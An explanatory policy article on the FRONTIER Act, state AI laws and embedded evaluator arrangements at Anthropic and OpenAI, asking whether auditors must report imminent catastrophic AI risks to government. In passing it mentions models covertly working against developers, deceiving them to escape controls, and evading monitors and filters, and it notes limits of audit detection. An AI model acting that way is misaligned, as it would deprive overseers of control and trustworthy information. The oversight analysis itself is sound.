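# Duties of independent auditors to report catastrophic AI risks, and government powers to restrict model deployment

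## What is an audit of frontier AI, and how could its findings stop a model?

In an audit of frontier AI, an outside body examines the most capable AI models and how their developer manages the dangers they pose. The auditor may test a model, read internal documents or interview staff, and then gives its own judgement. So far these audits have mostly been voluntary. Lawmakers have taken an interest because an auditor with deep access might be the first outsider to learn of a danger that could kill many people. That would raise the questions of whether the auditor must tell the government and what the government could do about the model.

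The United States has not settled what an audit of frontier AI is or how its findings could stop a model. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill of July 2026, would require certain auditors to report an imminent catastrophe and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the model by emergency order. A month earlier, a US government order had taken two models from the developer Anthropic offline without such a statute. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before a House committee, and St. George (2026), in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, reported in mid-September that Congress expected no vote on AI regulation soon.

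### Frontier models and their developers

Two definitions of a frontier model are in use. The FRONTIER Act counts a general-purpose model if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts any general-purpose model whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. Nearly fifty people from audit bodies, universities and think tanks put their names to that paper, which sets out in detail what an audit of such models would involve. A model can meet one definition but not the other. A two-year-old model may exceed the computing threshold but perform too far behind the leaders to meet the paper's definition, even though it has become no safer. A small model with unusually efficient training could meet the paper's definition while falling below the computing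 threshold.

Either way, there are only a few such companies, because training costs so much. The bill applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes one sponsor, Rep. Scott Franklin, referring to "the handful of companies." OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are named most often.

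Many of these companies have published a safety framework, a document in which the developer commits to looking for certain dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards if it finds them. Twelve companies had one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer follows its framework, or whether following it would help much.

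### Testing, compliance and adequacy

People use the word "audit" for at least three different jobs.

Capability testing checks what a model can do, such as write working attack code or supply a missing step in making a weapon. The tester needs to send the model prompts and read its answers, which is roughly the access a paying customer gets. But Brundage and colleagues point out that setting an upper bound on a system's risk also depends on testing versions without the safety guardrails, and sometimes on retraining the model and testing the result.

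A compliance review asks whether the developer does what its framework promises. The evidence is mostly board minutes, internal reports, approval emails, system logs and interviews with staff. Homewood and colleagues describe how a reviewer might turn a promise into specific checks. If the developer has promised to keep its safety argument for a model accurate after release, the reviewer can ask whether two named employees are responsible for monitoring it, whether anyone reviews the threats every quarter, and whether a meeting follows each release. Vague promises are harder to check. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, described its own risk thresholds as "speculative", which leaves a reviewer little to check against.

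An adequacy reviewer judges whether the framework would control the risk if the developer followed it fully. A company can pass its compliance review by keeping every promise in a weak framework. The adequacy reviewer needs all the access that the other two jobs need, and also a standard to judge by, which is harder to get. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" on managing these risks, so two competent reviewers could disagree about the same evidence without either having made a mistake.

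The FRONTIER Act includes all three jobs, and it requires the body that judges adequacy to report an imminent catastrophe.

### How much an auditor can see

An auditor can have black-box access (sending prompts and reading answers), gray-box access (also seeing some of the internals) or white-box access (seeing everything, including the model weights, the numbers learned in training). Brundage and colleagues built on these distinctions to define four AI Assurance Levels, meant to indicate how far to trust an audit's conclusion. The costs are their own rough estimates, given "with very high uncertainty".

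| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor would miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documentation | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
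| AAL-2, moderate | Months; gray-box access, samples of logs, interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware supply chains | Several million dollars a year |
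| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, the authors considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable. They thought AAL-2 could follow by mid-year, and they called AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They counted a review by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, as one of the first audits to reach AAL-1. METR had reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The authors recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies.

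An auditor can report only what it knows, so for a duty to report, the column of misses matters more than the column of successes. At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, which gives the company a good deal of control over what the auditor can report.

### Which work could reveal an imminent danger

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compared audits of the model, of the technical systems around it and of the company's governance. Audits of the model, such as capability tests, gave the most direct signal of dangerous capabilities but went out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards. The paper is about a company's own auditors, but the comparison also applies to independent ones.

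But a model can have a dangerous capability without posing an imminent danger. A model that could help someone build a weapon is a remote threat while only three trusted researchers have access to it, but an urgent one if a thief has just copied the weights. To tell these situations apart, an auditor has to know who is using the model, whether the filters are on and whether anyone has broken in. That information is in access logs and incident records, which compliance reviewers read but capability testers usually don't see.

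Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of drawing a conclusion about a whole company from one part of it. An auditor may correctly find that the flagship product is well controlled, but the company may also be running a riskier research model internally. Or the public interface may be well defended but not the servers that hold the weights, so a thief could steal the weights and run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested.

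Audits can also come too late. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise long before release, while the developer is using the model internally. An annual compliance review would catch an impending disaster only by chance. Auditors would probably have a better chance if they could both test models and read operational records, and if they remained there over time. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's, come closest to this, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that OpenAI's first agreements in November fell short of that access.

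### Confidentiality and the duty to report

An auditor usually works under a contract with the developer that requires secrecy. Brundage and colleagues describe these contracts as custom agreements whose terms regulators and the public rarely see.

There are decent reasons for the secrecy. Auditors may learn how a company protects its weights, so a careless or dishonest auditor is a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite research that found third parties caused 247 security incidents at public firms between 2000 and 2020. In biology, even the test questions and their answers may be unsafe to publish. Employees also sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from their own management, and they would be less likely to do so if they expected those problems to be published.

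The full audit report goes to the company's board and executives and, under the scheme Brundage and colleagues propose, to regulators "in some cases". An auditor that finds something lethal tells the client. If the client does nothing, the auditor may have no right to tell anyone else, and may fear a lawsuit from a much richer company. Other people who need the warning may not get it either. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that models from different developers may share a vulnerability, and calls for ways to send outsiders' findings to everyone who might have to act.

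A statutory duty to report would override the secrecy clause in the auditor's contract for whatever the duty covers, because a promise to break the law is generally unenforceable. It would also let the auditor truthfully tell its client that the law required the report, whereas an auditor that is only permitted to report has to choose to harm its client, and the client will know that it chose to.

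Homewood and colleagues list self-censorship by employees as a weakness of outside reviews, and a duty on reviewers to report certain findings to the government gives staff another reason to keep quiet. This seems a fair argument for keeping the duty narrow. It's a weaker argument against having one at all, since the duty would cover only the few findings that people outside the company must know about.

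### Developer, auditor, employee

The auditor is only one of three people who might raise the alarm.

Developers know the most about their models and usually learn of problems first, so laws on frontier AI tend to start with developers' own reports of critical safety incidents, such as the theft of weights or the loss of control over a model. Many of these reports come after something has already gone wrong. The FRONTIER Act would also require large developers to report catastrophic risks from their models, including models they use only in-house. The weakness is that each company decides whether a risk is serious enough to report, and it loses money if the government agrees that the risk is serious.

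Employees see daily practice that visiting auditors will not. The law mostly does not require them to report wrongdoing, but whistleblower protections forbid employers to retaliate against those who do. In 2024 current and former staff of frontier companies signed an open letter asking for "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which concerns a hypothetical government-led project, points out that if employees must prove a "substantial and specific danger" to be protected, this may be hard when experts disagree about the risk. It mentions a proposal to require only a reasonable belief that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

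There is some evidence that a duty to report would lead employees to speak up. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* recounts survey experiments in which the researchers Lobel and Feldman asked 2,000 employees what they would do if they discovered that their company was defrauding the government on a construction contract. The results suggested that when people find an act morally offensive, a duty to report may be enough to get them to report it, and that offering a reward could even backfire. However, the employees were only predicting their behaviour, and nearly everyone recognises that overcharging the government is wrong, while an engineer with a worrying test result has a less clear-cut case.

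An auditor depends less on the developer than an employee does and has more technical credibility than most whistleblowers, but it can examine only what it has access to.

### From finding to order

For an auditor's discovery to stop a model, six things have to happen in turn:

1. The auditor makes a finding, meaning an observation such as a test result or a gap in the logs.
2. The auditor judges that the finding meets the legal threshold for a report.
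3. The auditor reports to an official with power to act.
4. The agency decides whether it agrees, usually after hearing from the developer.
5. The agency issues an order that restricts or suspends the model.
6. A court reviews the order if the developer challenges it.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, from Rep. Trahan's office, contains all six. The decision would pass from the auditor to the Commerce Secretary and then, if challenged, to a federal court in Washington, each knowing less about the model than the one before. The auditor would have 72 hours to refer its determination to the Secretary, who would have to make a written finding before a final order.

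A hypothetical case shows how an audit can find a danger and still fail to stop a model. A testing firm has three weeks with a new model. With the safety filter off, the model supplies an unpublished step in making a nerve agent in 4 of 50 attempts, and release is ten days away. The firm would have found nothing if the developer had provided only the filtered version. The firm's chemist considers the result a disaster, but the project lead thinks the danger is remote because the filter blocked all the same requests, and they argue for a week. Their contract lets them tell only the client, so unless a statute overrides it, they write to the developer and wait. Suppose they do report to the government, and their letter reaches an official on a Friday. The agency has no chemist available, and by Monday the developer has sent a confident rebuttal. The agency issues an order anyway, but it covers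 only the public release, and two hundred engineers keep using the model in-house with the filter off. The developer then argues in court that the danger can't be imminent because the filter stopped every request the firm tried. The judge confirms this in the firm's own test log and suspends the order.

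## What may auditors tell a government today?

The testing firm in that example could write only to its client. Evaluators inside the leading developers now have more freedom to publish, but their contracts still determine most of what they may disclose. State laws on frontier AI have a limited effect on this because they put the duty to report incidents on the developer.

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to the company. The evaluators would "report incidents", among other things, but the pledge, as quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), doesn't specify who would receive the reports. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. But bank supervisors work for the government, so a regulator learns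 whatever they learn, whereas METR is a private nonprofit that holds Anthropic's confidential information under contract.

The arrangement began in October. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has employee-like access and will publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic can't veto publication, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Anthropic also lists the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture among its evaluators.

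Giving up the veto is a real change, because Anthropic could veto publication of an earlier review of how it assessed the risk of misaligned models, and could redact any part of the text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed those terms in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and wrote that Anthropic had redacted nothing.

The first results from deeper access came on November 5, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time Anthropic redacted a lot, on the grounds that the information could help other developers move faster. The evaluators wrote that they could share their highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative. METR had the right to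 disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

METR also used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. So an evaluator can contradict Anthropic in public on a serious question, but it can't publish all the evidence. An official who has to justify an order in court needs that evidence more than the evaluator's conclusion.

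### Four evaluators at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise of employee-like access in September. The agreements OpenAI announced on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are narrower. Each of the four evaluators has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Two of the four have described their own terms: Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz quotes further terms for Apollo and the scopes for METR and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally.

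| Evaluator | Work at OpenAI | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, assessing whether models covertly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports. OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December, assessing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | One report, which OpenAI sees first and may redact. Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
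| METR | Searching OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that its tests and monitors may have missed | Its findings, under OpenAI's general terms on redaction and delay |
| Goodfire | Analysing the insides of models to monitor and debug training | General lessons as the work proceeds. The main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that when an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the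 relationships over time. But an engineer who wants to report a danger quietly will not want the company told first.

A separate problem is that assessors may have to wait before publishing what they find. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September, include time to fix problems before findings are published, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Security researchers have long worked this way, because publishing a flaw before it is repaired helps attackers. Waiting makes less sense if the harm will occur before the repair, unless the assessor can warn officials privately in the meantime.

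### No agreed route to a government

The terms above deal with publication. None requires an evaluator to warn a government or expressly allows it to. In Transluce's account, the fullest of them, disputes go from a contact at OpenAI to executives and then to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which also receives the unredacted findings. The account mentions no government agency.

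If Transluce found something alarming in the internal-only model it has permission to examine, it could tell OpenAI's executives and the board committee, but it could not publish. Whether it could write privately to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, would depend on the wording of a confidentiality clause that its summary does not reproduce. This uncertainty matters because the public has no other way to learn about a model that nobody outside the company can use.

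Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should have access to or "how they should report what they find".

Some evaluators have contacts in government. METR, for example, partners with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. But working with an agency on testing methods does not release an evaluator from its promise to keep a company's secrets.

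### What state law requires

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months.

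The law does not require an outside audit, and it places no duties to the state on outside evaluators. A large developer must still describe in its published framework how it uses third parties to assess risk, and must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model.

Auditors may still report voluntarily. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel through which developers and members of the public can report a critical safety incident, and an auditor is a member of the public. But the statute lists four kinds of incident, and three of them require that someone has already been harmed. These are stolen or altered weights that lead to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed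 to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

The nerve agent finding from the earlier example would not qualify, because nobody has been hurt, the weights have not leaked, and the model did what the testers asked. The developer would have to give California a summary of its risk assessment when it released the model, which was ten days away. It might also have to mention the finding in its next quarterly submission.

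As amended, New York's RAISE Act requires no outside audit and gives auditors no duty to report. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The amendments brought the act close to California's law and removed a ban on unreasonably risky releases.

Illinois's SB 315 also relies on developers to report incidents but, unlike the other two, it requires large developers to have outside audits. This gets auditors into companies that might otherwise refuse them. The requirement doesn't by itself make the auditor answerable to the state, since it is the developer who must arrange the audit.

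Auditors can affect these reports indirectly. In California the reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident, and a company whose auditor has described one in a letter will find it hard to argue later that it had not discovered it. Fines can reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. An auditor can therefore write its finding in the statute's terms, date the letter and ask the developer to confirm that it has reported the incident. This only works for events that meet the statute's definition of an incident, and the auditor may never find out whether the state received a report.

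### Whistleblower protection

SB 53 protects employees of a frontier developer who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and may not use a contract to stop them. Earlier drafts also covered contractors and unpaid advisers, but the final law does not. A METR evaluator working at Anthropic's offices therefore has less protection under SB 53 than an Anthropic risk analyst.

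General employment law fills part of the gap. California's Labor Code forbids employers to retaliate against workers who report suspected violations of law to the government, and a state appeals court held in *McVeigh v. Recology San Francisco* (2013) that this includes violations by someone other than the employer. An auditing firm in California therefore could not lawfully fire its chemist for reporting a client's crime. New York's equivalent covers substantial and specific dangers to public health as well as breaches of law. It also protects some contractors, but only individuals with no employees of their own, and the danger must come from the business they work for. A freelance tester hired directly by a developer might qualify, but an auditing firm would not.

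A developer can't fire an auditing firm's staff, but it can end the firm's contract, refuse it access to the next model and hire someone else. Even generous employment law doesn't protect the firm from this kind of retaliation, which it has most reason to fear. The False Claims Act already protects contractors and agents, as well as employees, who try to stop fraud against the federal government. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would likewise extend protection to independent contractors who report AI dangers.

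### Can a confidentiality agreement bar a warning?

A developer can sue an auditor who breaks a confidentiality agreement to warn the government. Whether the developer would win depends largely on whether the auditor was reporting something illegal.

The surveying company in *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun* (1972) was in a position close to the auditor's. An oil driller hired it to measure the course of a well and had it promise to keep the results secret. The survey showed that the well ran beneath a neighbour's land. The company told the neighbour, and the driller sued it for breaking its promise. A federal appeals court refused to enforce the promise, because public policy favours exposing wrongdoing over keeping a contract that conceals it.

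Federal law also protects some disclosures. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, an individual who discloses a trade secret to a government official in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of law, is immune from liability under trade secret law. The Securities and Exchange Commission forbids anyone to use a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from contacting it about a possible securities violation, which could matter if a developer had misled investors about a danger.

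These protections share a weakness, because a model can be extremely dangerous even if no one has broken the law. SB 53 narrows the problem somewhat by requiring large developers to follow their own published frameworks and prohibiting them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who finds that a developer has skipped a promised safeguard can now report a suspected violation, whereas before 2026 the lapse might have been only a broken promise. But an auditor who concludes that the framework itself is too weak, which may well be the more frightening finding, has no violation to report.

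In that case, the auditor would have to rely on the general rule that courts may refuse to enforce a contract when a strong public interest outweighs it. A court would probably protect a truthful, private warning to the right official about imminent deaths, but it is much harder to predict how it would treat a warning about a 5% chance of disaster next year. Either way, the auditor learns whether it is protected only after it has sent the warning and the developer has sued, and a small nonprofit may not be able to afford the legal fees even if it wins.

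### The case for voluntary reporting

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal for developers to share safety-critical information with government, other companies and independent experts. Developers know things about their models that officials need in order to regulate sensibly. The paper considered both voluntary and regulatory routes. At the time, an executive order from President Biden already required some reports on the largest models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

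The voluntary route is faster. Anthropic went from Amodei's pledge to a working METR team in about a month, while the FRONTIER Act has been in committee for longer than that. Developers can also share more when they trust the recipient, and they may restrict an evaluator's access if they expect the evaluator to report every ambiguous result to the authorities. Some developers now disclose bad news voluntarily. In September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models.

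One objection is that all of this depends on the developer's consent. Gyges argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and also points to the social ties between METR's staff and employees of AI companies. The objection about consent seems stronger to me, since the developer would control access with or without those ties. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on development decisions.

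Anthropic's record so far is better than sceptics might have predicted. It could have blocked the October review but left it unredacted, and it let METR publish a disagreement about the early warning threshold. However, METR had also concluded that the catastrophic risk was low. No developer has yet had to decide whether to let an evaluator tell the government that the developer's most profitable model should be taken offline.

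Without waiting for Congress, developers could remove some of the doubt by adding a contract clause that lets the evaluator contact a named agency in confidence if it believes many people are in imminent danger. The company would consent before knowing what the evaluator would find. The clause would be a very small burden on a careful developer, and an evaluator could publicly disclose that it had asked for one and been refused. However, the clause would permit a warning without requiring one, and the company could leave it out of the next contract.

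## What would the FRONTIER Act require auditors to report?

The FRONTIER Act would require auditors licensed under the bill, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of determining that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers can now leave this duty out of their contracts with auditors. But only the very largest developers would have to hire an IVO. Other companies could train equally dangerous models with an auditor who has no duty to warn the government, or with no auditor at all.

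### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House bill that Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, filed in July sorts developers first by computing power and then by money.

| Tier | Test | Outside auditor | Auditor's duty to refer a danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | None | None |
| Large frontier developer | The same, plus revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | A compliance auditor, every year | None |
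| Very large frontier developer | The same computing test, plus revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | An IVO, as well as the compliance auditor | To the Commerce Secretary, within 72 hours |

The financial tests cover the previous three years, and a company must meet both to move up a tier. A start-up that had spent $20 billion but barely begun to sell anything would stay in the bottom tier and need no outside auditor, however capable its model. The Commerce Department could not correct this by regulation, because the bill lets it raise the thresholds but not lower them.

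In the middle tier, the auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own safety framework. The auditor can demand the records and interviews it reasonably needs, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The report goes to the developer, which then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send that copy to federal officials. The drafting is unclear here, because another clause seems to entitle the Commerce Department to the unredacted version. The developer may also bind the auditor to confidentiality and restrict its note-taking. The bill does not require this auditor to tell the government about a danger it finds.

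Cost is a poor reason to limit IVO audits to the top tier. Brundage and colleagues put a moderate audit at $1 million or more, and a middle-tier developer has spent at least $1 billion on AI. A shortage of competent IVOs is a better reason, and the bill would have the Government Accountability Office report each year on whether there are enough of them. Either way, Congress could give the compliance auditor a duty to refer without requiring any more audits. That auditor isn't hired to judge whether the safeguards are adequate, so it would miss a lot, but it would no longer have to keep quiet about what it happened to find.

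### What the IVO must send, and when

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Developers would then have to retain an IVO within a year of the day the first one with spare capacity got its licence. If Commerce issued that licence on the day the rules were due, a developer could wait until about eighteen months after the bill became law to retain an IVO. The wait could be longer, because the bill sets no deadline for the first licence. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the Under Secretary's office rests on one line in the bill's definitions.

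The IVO would continuously monitor the developer, including models used only in-house. It would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least every six months. Each report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, whereas OpenAI sees Transluce's report first. The report must list any failures and recommend corrections, and the lead assessor must certify that it omits nothing material. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do, and the IVO has a week to judge whether that is enough. The developer must send the IVO's judgment to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the report.

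Between reports, the IVO must issue a supplemental report within seven days if it determines that new information or a change in the model has overturned an earlier finding that the safeguards were acceptable. It must also issue one if the corrections it recommended would no longer be enough, or if something the developer told the government has become untrue. The supplemental report must assess whether the problem poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

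If the IVO determines that a model's safeguards fall short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter "as soon as practicable" and within 72 hours. The referral goes to the Commerce Secretary, who can issue an emergency order, rather than to the Under Secretary. State attorneys general can also sign up to receive referrals. The IVO doesn't have to tell the developer about the referral. An IVO that failed in any of these duties would lose its licence, but the bill's daily fines of up to $1 million for breaking the audit rules apply only to developers.

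Developers in all three tiers must themselves report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. If they discover an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The list of incidents is wider than California's because it includes theft of the weights and loss of control even if nobody gets hurt.

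Still, both deadlines apply only after something on the list has happened. A developer that discovers its model can help make a nerve agent has not had an incident, so it has no deadline to meet. It would have to publish its risk assessments when it released the model, but it might discover a danger later. Large developers must also send the Under Secretary a summary of catastrophic risks, normally every three months, but the summary has to cover only risks from internal use. The IVO's reports are therefore the only prompt warnings the bill requires about a danger that has not yet led to an incident.

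### One danger at two developers

Suppose the bill has passed, and a very large developer has released the nerve agent model from the earlier example with a filter that blocks dangerous requests. The IVO takes all the time the bill allows.

| Date in 2029 | Event | Deadline under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, January 15 | The IVO's regular report finds the safeguards acceptable | Next regular report by July 15 |
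| Monday, March 5 | A user posts a way around the filter | None |
| Wednesday, March 7 | The IVO tries the method, and the model supplies the unpublished step in 4 of 50 attempts | None |
| Monday, March 12 | The IVO determines that its January finding no longer holds | Supplemental report by March 19 |
| Thursday, March 15, noon | The IVO determines that the catastrophic risk is imminent | Referral by noon on Sunday, March 18 |
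| Sunday, March 18, noon | The IVO refers the matter to the Commerce Secretary | None for the Secretary |
| Monday, March 19 | The IVO sends the supplemental report | Developer's reply by March 26, IVO's opinion by April 2, developer's submission to the Under Secretary by April 9 |

The Secretary hears eleven days after the test because the 72-hour period does not start until day eight. The developer's own deadlines never start, because a user who uses prompts to get past a model's filter has not stolen the weights, and the developer has not lost control of the model in any ordinary sense. If the developer had found evidence on the morning of March 5 that someone had copied the weights, it would have had until the morning of March 8 to tell the Under Secretary. If lives were at imminent risk, it would have had until March 6 to tell the police.

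If the same model belonged to a developer with $3 billion in revenue, $8 billion in AI spending and no IVO, no licensed outsider would have judged its safeguards. Its compliance auditor might be on site on March 7 and find the company's own test of the bypass in an internal log, with the same 4 successes in 50. The auditor's job is to check the company against its framework. If the framework allowed 30 days to deal with a new bypass, the company would be in full compliance.

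A conscientious auditor would mention the test anyway. If it delivered its annual report on April 30, the developer would have until May 30, 84 days after the auditor saw the log, to publish a redacted copy and send it to the Commerce Department. The developer could redact the passage about the test on grounds of public safety.

The auditor could try to volunteer the information sooner through a confidential channel that the bill would set up for the public, but the channel would cover only critical safety incidents. The Under Secretary would have to review reports from developers but could choose whether to read those from the public. An auditor that used the channel to report a danger when no incident had occurred would be about as exposed to a lawsuit as it is now.

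### When has an auditor "determined" something?

The eight days before the 72-hour period begins reflect a weakness in the drafting. A developer's 72 hours begin when it has enough information to support a reasonable belief, even if no one there has drawn the conclusion, but an IVO's begin only when it makes its own decision. An IVO that didn't want to upset its client could order more tests or ask for a second chemist's opinion without missing a deadline, as long as it hadn't reached a conclusion.

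It's also unclear who has to make the determination that leads to a referral. A lead assessor must sign the regular reports, but no such rule applies to referrals. If the IVO's chemist is certain and the project lead is not, the IVO may not have made a determination. Subcontractors take on the IVO's duties for their share of the work, so a specialist laboratory doing the chemistry might have to refer the matter itself, which would help if the laboratory knew it had that duty.

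There are good reasons to let an auditor finish its work first. Early results are often wrong, and a referral could lead to the suspension of a product that millions of people use. If IVOs had to refer every frightening result within 72 hours, officials would receive many false alarms and might start to ignore them.

The supplemental report closes part of the gap, because an IVO can more easily conclude that its last report is out of date than that a catastrophe is imminent. Once it concludes that the report is out of date, it has seven days to state in writing whether the danger is imminent, and a written "yes" would surely count as a determination. The IVO must also keep the material behind its reports for at least five years, so an investigator could later work out what it knew and when. The Under Secretary can demand a new assessment at any time, but would need some reason to suspect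 a problem. These measures don't help much if the IVO puts off both conclusions.

Congress could fix most of this without changing the referral by starting the seven-day clock for supplemental reports the same way as the developer's clock. The IVO would then have seven days from learning facts that cast serious doubt on its last report, which is probably long enough for a second round of tests. In the example, the clock would have started on March 7, and the Under Secretary would have had the report by March 14.

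### The Secretary may do nothing

An IVO that makes a referral is only asking the Secretary to consider an emergency order, which the Secretary "may" then issue. The bill sets no deadline for the decision and does not require the Secretary to reply to the IVO or explain a refusal. Congress would hear about each order within three days and receive a report twice a year on the use of the power, but those provisions cover orders, so Congress might not hear about a referral that the Secretary ignored.

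Requiring the Secretary to issue an order after an IVO's warning would be worse than leaving the decision to the Secretary. It would let a private organization take a model off the market on its own judgement, even if the Secretary had better chemists or intelligence that the IVO lacked. But the Secretary could still be required to respond. If the Secretary had to decide within, say, five days and give Congress written reasons for a refusal, the Secretary would keep control over the order and a warning would be harder to ignore.

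For now, the only outside check comes from the state attorneys general who have signed up to receive referrals. If no order followed a referral, an attorney general could press the Secretary to issue one, or sue the developer if it had broken the audit rules. However, the bill doesn't clearly require a developer to make the corrections its IVO recommends. The developer has to describe what it will do and submit the IVO's opinion of the plan. A developer that did both on time but left the danger in place might owe no fine.

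### From the June draft to the July bill

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, first proposed IVOs in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released on June 4, 2026. The draft called for audits of the leading developers twice a year, as Tech Times reported in *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Trahan's office argued in its *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) that private auditors would be "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper identified Illinois's audit requirement as the nearest precedent.

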